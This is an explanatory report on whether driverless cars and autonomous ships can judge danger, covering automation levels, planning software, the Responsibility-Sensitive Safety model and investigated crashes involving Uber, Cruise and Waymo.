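# Driverless cars and autonomous ships: can machines judge danger to life?

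## What does it mean for a car or a ship to judge danger?

In a driverless car, an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, and no human is expected to watch the road or take over. The ADS is the hardware and software that steer, brake, watch for other road users and respond to them. An autonomous ship can carry out key functions, above all navigation, without human intervention. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers every day in several American cities, while autonomous ships are mostly still on trial. Both vehicles are heavy and move among people, so sooner or later both will face situations in which someone could die and no human is in a position to act. People who ask whether a machine can judge danger usually have those situations in mind.

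### Who is driving

The common vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere), by how they divide the work between the human and the system.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system cannot go on | Where it works |
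|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial | The human driver | The human driver | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional | The ADS | A human, when the ADS issues an alert | Limited conditions |
| 4, high | The ADS | The ADS | Limited conditions |
| 5, full | The ADS | The ADS | Wherever a typical human driver could manage |

The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed at the same time, which can look like a car driving itself. But it cannot recognise some events on the road, so the human has to watch for them and respond. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise work this way, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute adds that supervising is itself risky, because monotony reduces attention and many drivers trust the technology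 too much. Level 2 is therefore driver assistance, and a crash in such a car is evidence about the human and the machine together.

At Level 3, the human may stop watching but must respond to an alert, and the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. Level 4 removes that duty, so the person in the car can be asleep. IIHS classifies Waymo's taxis as Level 4. It says that Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not yet exist, so in practice "driverless car" means a Level 4 car.

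The manufacturer assigns a feature's level to state what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify that level. A higher level does not mean better driving. At Level 4, the ADS has the task of responding to a pedestrian, but the level does not measure how well it does so.

For ships, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, drew up four degrees of autonomy while it reviewed how its treaties would apply. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* describes them as follows:

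- Degree one: seafarers on board operate the ship, with some automated processes and computer support for their decisions.
- Degree two: people elsewhere control the ship, and seafarers on board can take over.
- Degree three: people elsewhere control the ship, and nobody is on board.
- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

This resembles the scale for cars, but two of the four degrees describe remote control, and SAE International does not count remote driving as automation. IMO's umbrella term, maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), therefore includes many ships that a person is steering. IMO also noted in 2018 that the degrees do not form a hierarchy and that one ship could operate at several of them during a single voyage.

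The degrees of autonomy may also be falling out of use. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* that the safety code IMO adopted in May 2026 defines four levels of autonomy. Shipping Australia (2026) disagrees, saying that the degrees served the earlier review and the code no longer uses them. DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* fits the second account better, since it describes a code that applies to single functions as well as to whole ships. For example, a ship might keep lookout automatically while a human still decides when to turn. Asking which functions run without a human, and when, is then more useful than asking how autonomous the ship is.

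### Where the design stops

Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads or waters, weather, speeds and other conditions its maker designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a feature for slow traffic on freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Another is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. The maker sets these limits, sometimes for commercial reasons unrelated to the technology.

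Level 3 and Level 4 systems are supposed to monitor their own limits and not operate outside them. That is simple when the limit is a line on a map, but much harder when it is fog or a row of cones that a road crew put out ten minutes ago. Under the standard, the ADS determines when a change in conditions is serious enough to end normal driving. If a system needs visible lane lines and the paint has worn away, it can rely on a digital map or follow the car in front for a short stretch, but it has to end normal driving if the paint stays missing.

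When a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. It may pull onto the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, or simply stop in its lane. The risk is only as low as the situation allows, so a car stopped in a lane with moving traffic may still be hit from behind by a lorry.

Remote assistance can often keep the trip from ending there. A distant human gives the ADS information or advice, and the ADS keeps driving. (In remote driving, the distant human steers or brakes.) SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the system to proceed. The ADS did all the driving, but a person worked out that the object was harmless. We therefore need to know whether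 a person helped before crediting a driverless car with handling an odd situation.

### Off the list

Designers and testers work from descriptions of situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, the vehicle ahead braking hard, or another ship crossing from the right. A type of situation they have described in advance is called an enumerated scenario. No list of these scenarios is complete, and people often worry that driverless cars and autonomous ships will fail in situations that aren't on the list. This worry combines three separate difficulties.

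- A new combination of familiar elements. The system has dealt with roadworks, heavy rain and cyclists, but never with a cyclist riding the wrong way through roadworks in heavy rain.
- An unfamiliar object or event, such as a sofa sliding off a trailer or a hole opening in the road. The system may not need to identify the thing. Registering that it is solid and in the way might be enough, though a system that stops for everything it cannot identify will also stop for empty bags.
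- A case in which following the rule would cause harm. Here nothing need be unfamiliar, the rule included. A solid line forbids crossing into the next lane, a cyclist has just fallen in front of the car, it is too late to brake, and the next lane is empty.

Success with one of these is weak evidence of success with the others. An engineer who has shown that a system copes with unusual combinations of traffic and weather has not shown that it will cross a solid line to protect the cyclist, even if it detects her.

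A milder version of the rule problem is much more common. SAE International mentions a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a particular stop sign. Obeying the sign might hurt nobody, but the officer's instruction overrides it, and a driver has to recognize that from the scene.

### Judgement in parts

Judgement is too broad to test as a whole, so it helps to break it into abilities: noticing danger, predicting what others will do, choosing an action in time, and recognising when the usual rule does not fit. When applied to a machine, these terms describe functions and do not imply an inner life.

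Two of the four appear more or less directly in SAE International's list of the tasks that make up driving. The list includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events; preparing and carrying out a response; and planning manoeuvres. Prediction is not listed separately, but planning a path around a pedestrian seems to require some estimate of where she will be in two seconds.

All three of these abilities can be measured. A tester can pull a dummy into the road and record how far away the car was when the system detected it. To test prediction, the tester can use recorded traffic to compare the path the system forecast for a cyclist with the path the cyclist took. To test the choice of action, the tester checks whether braking or steering began early enough, and whether another action would have turned out better. Measuring each ability separately is useful because a collision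 looks much the same from outside whether the system missed the pedestrian, expected her to wait at the kerb, or braked half a second late.

It is hard to test whether a machine can recognise that the usual rule does not fit, because any exception a tester stages is one that someone has already thought of. Keeping the exception from the designers helps, but only until they see the result. So a lot of the evidence has to come from the road, where nobody planned the exception.

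*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back the traffic behind them, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. Waymo said that the construction zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. Cones and patrol cars are common objects, so the system seems to have detected them but failed to infer that ordinary freeway driving was over for the moment. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), said that an automated vehicle can identify everything about the roadway but that often "it can't understand context". The reports do not include the system's internal record,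 so a simpler failure of perception remains possible.

It is disputed whether all four abilities together would amount to judgement in the full sense, but they can be measured either way. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly because it considers even the most advanced ADS not to be "self-governing", since it runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands. That argument concerns the legal sense of autonomy and leaves the larger philosophical question open.

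### Seconds on the road, minutes at sea

Cars and ships need these abilities on very different timescales. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, and hard braking on a dry road stops it in roughly another 14 metres once the brakes engage. Two cars approaching head-on at that speed from 100 metres apart have under four seconds before they collide. Two ships approaching head-on at 14 knots each from six nautical miles apart have almost thirteen minutes.

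The ships need much of that time. A large loaded ship has no real brakes. It can run its engine astern, but it may still travel kilometres before it stops, and a turn takes hundreds of metres to have much effect. A car can leave a decision late and still brake in time, but a ship has to commit while the other vessel is far off and it is unclear what that vessel will do. Ships therefore rely more on prediction and less on last-moment reaction than cars do.

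A car that has stopped at the kerb is usually out of trouble, but a ship that stops its engine in open water drifts with the wind and current. A minimal risk condition is therefore harder to work out for a ship.

### What is in service at the end of 2026

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with a limited start in Austin in 2024. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in September, bringing the total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In late October, Waymo reported that it operated in 15 metropolitan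 areas and provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*.

After the November incidents, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It still tests cars on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Within weeks, however, Waymo was extending its city-street service for unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 and over to a total of eight cities, as FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* reports.

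Motional, Tesla and Zoox are also expanding in American cities. But IIHS found that, of the companies reporting crashes to the federal government, only Waymo published its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Much of what is known about how driverless cars perform is therefore about Waymo's cars.

There is far less to count at sea. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as "currently limited", with a growing number in successful trials. The new code has applied to cargo ships on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026. Schuler reports that the trials are in several regions, particularly on shorter routes between ports, and IMO says most predictions limit autonomous operation to short voyages.

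MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports on a concept study by a group of companies for a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only under defined low-risk conditions, such as deep-sea passage. These conditions are effectively an operational design domain. Avikus, the partner responsible for the navigation system, expects conditionally unmanned bridges to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market. As part of the study, the partners will measure how quickly human crews respond, so that they can decide when the bridge needs people on it.

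## How does a driverless car recognise danger and choose what to do?

Driverless car software usually works in stages. It detects what is around the car, tracks it, and predicts where it will go. It then lays out possible paths, scores them, and sends the best one to the steering and brakes, repeating the whole process about ten times a second. Some newer systems use a single learned model for most of these stages. Companies publish little about the planning software in their cars, so most of the public detail comes from research planners that have run only in simulation, and from a model proposed in 2017 by Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

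Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour along a residential street. A tall van is parked at the kerb 40 metres ahead, and someone may be about to step out from behind it.

### From sensor data to the brake

A driverless car first detects what is around it. Cameras record colour and texture, radar measures distance and speed and works well in bad weather, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Software combines the readings into a description of the scene. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) write that this description should include lanes, road edges, vehicles and pedestrians with their speeds and accelerations, cones, police activity, and anything that blocks the view. A van belongs on the list twice, because the car must avoid it and because it could hide a person.

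A detector can report an object that isn't there, or it can miss a real one, measure it wrongly or misinterpret it, for example by getting the colour of a traffic light wrong. Even small measurement errors can matter. If a car is travelling at 30 metres a second and a stationary vehicle is 150 metres ahead, an error of five metres is only about 3 per cent of the distance, but it can place the vehicle at the side of the road instead of in the lane. The car needs to start braking at once only if the vehicle is in the lane.

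A single camera frame can show where a pedestrian is, but not how fast they are moving. The tracking stage estimates speed by linking detections from one moment to the next, so the system can identify a shape that keeps shifting to the right as one pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second. These estimates improve over several frames, so they are least reliable when a pedestrian has only just appeared. With tracking, the system can also keep a record of someone who walked behind a van two seconds ago and has not come out.

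The prediction stage extends each track into the future. A pedestrian whose shoulder is just showing past the van might wait, walk out or run, and a good predictor gives each of these futures a probability. Many research planners use something simpler. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) used a neural network that gives each nearby vehicle an expected position at every future step, with a bell-shaped spread around it. This method works fairly well for a car in its lane but badly for the pedestrian. If she will either wait or cross, the average of the two puts her a step or so off the kerb, where she may not be in either case. For pedestrians and cyclists, the paper used the recorded paths of real people with random noise added, instead of predictions, so its results are weak evidence about whether a system would foresee someone leaving the kerb.

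Next the planner needs a set of options, because it can't try every possible movement. With ten possible sideways accelerations and ten forward ones, there are 100 choices at the first step, 10,000 combinations after two steps and a million after three. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead build options from goals like those a driving instructor would give, such as staying behind a particular car or moving to one side of the lane, each with a level of urgency. That leaves about 10,000 options, each covering perhaps ten seconds, and the car chooses again every 100 milliseconds. At the van, the options would include holding speed, slowing while moving away from the van, and stopping.

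A cost function then gives each candidate path a single number, and the planner takes the path with the lowest number. This number is typically the sum of risk, lost time and discomfort. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the expected severity of a collision, so the planner weights the severity of each possible collision by its likelihood.

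Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car's software assigns a penalty of 1,000 points to a collision and one point to each second of delay. Covering the 40 metres to the van at 30 kilometres an hour instead of 50 takes about 1.9 seconds longer, so slowing adds 1.9 points. If holding speed carries a 1 per cent chance of a collision, its expected penalty is 10 points and the car slows. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected penalty is one point and the car continues at 50. Engineers settled most of the car's response to this pedestrian months earlier, when they chose the penalties and trained the predictor that estimates the chance of a collision.

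A planner that minimises a weighted sum of danger and travel time will always accept some extra danger if it saves enough time, so designers may add a risk limit that applies however much time would be saved. Li and Okhrin trained their planner to drive as well as it could while keeping accumulated risk below a threshold. Cost functions can also include terms for how fairly the risk falls on different people.

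The remaining steps use ordinary control engineering. In Li and Okhrin's planner, a smooth curve joins the car's current position to its target, and separate controllers correct its speed and steering. If the chosen path requires the car to slow to 30 kilometres an hour at the van, the speed controller sends a brake command.

A driverless car can also have a separate emergency-braking layer. When this layer detects that the car is about to hit something, it brakes hard without comparing alternative paths, whatever the planner has chosen. It is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the planner, so it needs its own software and preferably its own sensor.

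Automatic emergency braking comes from ordinary cars with human drivers. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which cars with automatic emergency braking and a collision warning had 64 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. These systems typically brake only one to two seconds before impact. Manufacturers set them that late because a false alarm makes the car brake hard for no reason, and the car behind may not stop in time. But at 50 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes one second before impact has just enough distance to stop, with no margin for delay. Emergency braking will therefore prevent some collisions and only make others less severe.

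### Time to collision, and where it misleads

The trigger of one to two seconds is a time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users meet if neither changes speed or course. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the measure to Hayward in 1972 and calls it the most used of its kind. Researchers disagree on how low it has to be to count as dangerous. *AgentDrive* (2026) sets the threshold for an unsafe event at 0.5 seconds, while *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) counts every moment with a time to collision under three seconds as critical.

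Time to collision can miss danger because it assumes that neither vehicle will change speed or course. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 10 metres a second behind one travelling at 9.99. The gap closes by a centimetre a second, so an emergency brake set to act two seconds before a predicted collision would not act until the cars were two centimetres apart. That is far too late if the car in front brakes. At exactly equal speeds, the time to collision is infinite however small the gap.

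The simple formula also applies only to vehicles following one another. For someone crossing the road, the software has to project the outlines of both road users forward and find when they first overlap. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) treats the simple formula as a special case of this calculation. Even the general calculation depends on an assumption about how each road user will move. If the software assumes that a pedestrian standing at the kerb, a metre from the car's path, will stay there, it finds no finite time to collision.

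Hidden road users are the worst case. While the pedestrian is behind the van, the car cannot measure her distance or speed, so it cannot calculate a time to collision. If she comes into view ten metres ahead, the result goes from undefined to 0.7 seconds in a single frame.

Other measures are more informative once the pedestrian is visible. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) recommends one for trucks that compares the braking a vehicle needs with the braking it can achieve. If the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and she is ten metres away, it needs to brake at 9.6 metres per second squared even with no delay, but on a dry road it can manage perhaps 7. The comparison shows immediately that the car can't stop in time, but it gives no earlier warning than the time to collision.

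### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The model in Mobileye's 2017 paper, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), deals with the possibility that time to collision leaves out, which is that the car in front suddenly brakes. It is an attempt to put the legal duty of care into mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not claim that a car following it will never be in a crash. A car with traffic on every side can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. Their aim is a car that never causes a crash, and they build it from five rules:

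- Do not hit a car from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give you, and do not take it by force.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The rule against hitting a car from behind gives a minimum following distance. It comes from a bad but reasonable case. The car in front brakes as hard as anyone should expect. The car behind keeps accelerating throughout its response time, and then brakes only as hard as its designers can guarantee. The gap has to be large enough that both cars stop without touching:

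d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

In this example, both cars travel at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds. Acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, minimum braking is 4 and maximum braking is 8.

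1. During the response time, the rear car covers 7.5 metres, plus 0.25 metres because it is accelerating.
2. It is now doing 16 metres a second, and braking at 4 it needs another 32 metres to stop.
3. The front car, braking at 8, stops in 14.06 metres.
4. The minimum distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 = 25.69 metres.

So the car should stay about 25.7 metres behind, or 1.7 seconds at that speed. Changing one assumption at a time changes this distance a lot.

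| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 25.7 m |
| Response time of 1 second instead of 0.5 | 38.1 m |
| Rear car sure to brake at 8 instead of 4 | 9.7 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 instead of 8 | 28.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 39.8 m |

If the designers assume 8 and the car in front brakes at 10, the 25.7 metres may be too little. In the formula's worst case, the rear car would still be doing about 17 kilometres an hour when it hit. Very pessimistic values would avoid this, but every car would then leave gaps too long for normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

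Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below the minimum. After the response time, the car must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If the car starts from a safe gap, it has just enough room to do this when the gap first becomes unsafe, so it restores a safe gap or stops without touching the car in front. The same reasoning applies to each later dangerous moment in the trip. The car works out its response to each other road user separately and obeys the strictest limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the part of the model that covers following in line and used a theorem prover, which is software for constructing and checking proofs, to prove that no collisions occur.

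### Slowing down before anyone appears

Much of what looks like a split-second choice at the van depends on what the car was doing several seconds earlier. Suppose the pedestrian steps out ten metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 kilometres an hour, it stops just under a metre short of her. From 50, with the same response, it travels seven metres before the brakes take hold and hits her at about 44 kilometres an hour.

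The car can also gain time to react by leaving more room between its path and the van. Someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour takes about 0.7 seconds to cross an extra metre, and a child running at 10 takes about half that. Moving over also gives the sensors a better view of the space behind the van.

*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark (2023)* compares two planners in a simulation of nearly this scene, with a pedestrian hidden between two parked cars. With the planner that did not account for hidden people, the car was still at its initial speed when it detected her five metres away, and it passed her with 0.3 metres to spare. With the planner that kept track of hidden areas, the car stopped briefly, let her cross, and then went on. At her walking speed of 0.84 metres a second, she would cover 0.3 metres in about a third of a second, so a slight change of timing could have turned the near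 miss into a collision.

Caution can also cause problems. In simulations reported in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018), a planner that did not account for hidden pedestrians sped up again and narrowly missed one. A more cautious planner slowed to about two metres a second, which shortened the distance over which it planned, and it could no longer find a path around the vehicle blocking its view.

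Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, derived a speed limit that would let a car stop for anyone who might emerge from behind a parked vehicle. This limit depends on the car's braking and reaction time, how well it detects hidden areas, and how fast the hidden person might move. They found that the car would have to slow dramatically even without worst-case assumptions. Human drivers, including prudent ones, usually don't slow down that much.

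Existing tests of emergency braking measure how a car reacts once a child is in view, not whether it anticipates the danger. In one test by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a child dummy emerges from behind a large parked vehicle at 5 kilometres an hour, but Graubohm and colleagues point out that even young children can run twice as fast. An automated car that sensibly slowed for the parked vehicle might also never encounter the dummy, unless the testers adjusted the dummy's timing.

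### Why no stage asks who should be hit

The planner compares paths, and nearly always one of them, usually one that involves braking, carries much less risk than the others. None of the stages involves choosing which person to hit. Li and Okhrin argue that attention to rare dilemmas obscures everyday choices, such as how closely to follow and when to yield, which together determine how safe the streets are.

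RSS goes further and rules out swapping one victim for another. Its rule about avoiding crashes applies only when the car can swerve or brake without causing a different collision. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* says that a car should even cross lane lines to avoid a crash. If a cyclist falls in front of it, for example, it should cross a solid line into an empty lane. A machine can therefore break a traffic rule for a good reason, provided that someone has written a general exception beforehand. If the car could avoid one person only by hitting another, the exception does not apply and the car keeps braking.

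If two paths both lead to a collision, a planner with a cost function still picks the one with the lower score, which depends partly on how severe the collision is estimated to be. The function's weights can therefore determine who gets hurt, even though no engineer wrote a rule about whom to spare.

### What the guarantee depends on

The main objection to formal rules like RSS is that their proofs hold only if the car perceives the scene correctly and the people around it behave as its designers assumed. If the detector misses the car in front, the system never applies the distance formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and reply to both points.

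One proposal for perception is to have three subsystems, built separately using different technologies, take a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem makes a dangerous mistake with probability p in an hour, the chance that the vote goes wrong is at most 6cp², where c measures how far the mistakes coincide and equals 1 if they are independent. If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, that chance is below the proposal's target of one in a billion. Engineers could then test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of driving data, instead of testing the whole system on a billion hours.

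The weak point is c. If two subsystems always failed together, c would be 100,000 and the vote would gain nothing. The paper acknowledges that fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that cameras then tend to miss objects while lidar tends to report ones that aren't there. That is plausible for weather, but checking it directly would mean observing enough joint failures to estimate how often they happen, and they are so rare that this could take much of the driving the scheme was supposed to save. Three subsystems also do not help with the van, which blocks the view of every sensor on that side of the car.

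RSS relies on assumptions about how other people will behave. This seems unavoidable, because a driver who allowed for everything others could physically do would never set off. But the guarantee then covers only crashes that the assumptions allow for. For example, the car may drive as if a hidden pedestrian will not dart out. If she does, the car may bear no responsibility under the model, even though she is hurt. Graubohm and colleagues object that RSS is mainly a way to exclude responsibility, when the remaining risk needs to be shown to be acceptable.

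They also find RSS apparently contradictory on hidden pedestrians. The RSS papers reject slowing for every possible hidden person as too defensive. Yet for the car to escape responsibility, its average speed between the moment a pedestrian appears and the impact must be lower than hers, which could mean passing the van at under 10 kilometres an hour. When Graubohm and colleagues reviewed European rules in 2023, the rules required "risk minimising behaviour" around hidden pedestrians but named no speed, so developers had to choose one.

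## What have driverless cars done in real emergencies and unforeseen situations?

Investigators have published enough detail about a few real emergencies to follow a car's software from the first sensor reading to the outcome. The fullest accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them (Education Week, 2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. The cases involve three American operators, Uber, Cruise and Waymo. They drew attention because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often such events happen, but they help show which part of the driving failed.

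### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system still under development. It was not driverless, because an employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so the crash is evidence about how the employee performed as well as the software.

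The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
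| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The sensors found her in time. At 5.6 seconds the car was about 110 metres away, and it could have stopped in under 30.

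The software then kept losing track of her direction of travel because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Although she was walking steadily across the road, it repeatedly treated her as a newly detected object and predicted her path from how objects of that class usually move. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary because they had no expected behaviour. Under either assumption, it did not predict that she would be in the car's path until she was already there.

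Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough. Uber's software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still infer a crossing from someone's movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. People often cross in the middle of a block, so the designers had left out an ordinary situation, on a route Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times.

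With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the software registered an emergency. It then held off braking for a full second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. Uber expected the employee to act in the meantime, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. After that second, the software was designed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. It would not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

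A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at 7 metres per second squared, the software's maximum, even 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the car's speed to about 18 mph by the time it hit her. But the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would have hit her at about 35 mph.

Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Although these are the manufacturer's own simulations and assume that the sensors worked perfectly, they support having a separate emergency-braking layer.

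The employee could probably have prevented the crash too. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for five of the last six seconds. When police recreated the scene at night, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away, though the officer was looking for her. At the car's actual speed, it would have taken nearly ten seconds to cover that distance. The NTSB gave the employee's distraction as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture.

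Uber changed all the relevant parts of the software. It now kept an object's history when the object's classification changed, and it treated crossing mid-block as something a pedestrian might do. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and braked hard even when that could only soften the impact. Uber also left Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation is good evidence that Uber had fixed this fault, but only weak evidence of how the software would handle another unfamiliar situation, because the engineers already knew what would happen.

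### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to notes by Luu on a law firm's report for Cruise, the taxi hit her, stopped, and then started moving again with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

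Exponent, an engineering consultancy that analysed the crash for Cruise, found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the human driver hit her (IoT M2M Council, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). After the taxi itself hit her, its system failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong (Carrier Management, 2024). Because of these errors, the taxi tried to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop.

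Pulling over is often a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, and it is usually right after scraping another vehicle, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car or against it. A person under a car is hard for outward-facing sensors to detect, but the system had been tracking a pedestrian moments earlier. If it had kept a record of her and treated her as present until it detected her somewhere else, that would have been a reason not to move.

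The obvious alternative was for the robotaxi to stay still until a human had checked, which would have blocked a lane for some minutes. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports the analysis's conclusion that a human driver would have done better. This conclusion is more credible because General Motors commissioned the analysis and had good reason to hope for a different one.

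California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise said one of the state's reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise paused all its driving nationwide, and its chief executive left. The company also cut 24 per cent of its workforce (Koopman, 2024).

### Santa Monica, January 2026

Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica, California, is a close real-life counterpart to the pedestrian behind the van. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned, empty, into a side street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road behind a large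 SUV, which hid her from the Waymo car. The car was doing 17 mph. It braked but hit her with its front right, near the headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo says its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

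The difference is larger than the speeds suggest, because a car's kinetic energy depends on the square of its speed:

- At 6 mph, the car has (6/17)², or about 12 per cent, of the energy it had at 17 mph.
- At 14 mph, it has (14/17)², or about 68 per cent.

The modelled human driver would have hit the girl at 14 mph, with more than five times as much energy as the Waymo car. If Waymo's figures are right, the system reacted very well once she came into view. But the 14 mph figure comes from the company's own model, and its statement does not give the reaction time or braking that the model assumed. NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the 17 mph but give no speed at impact.

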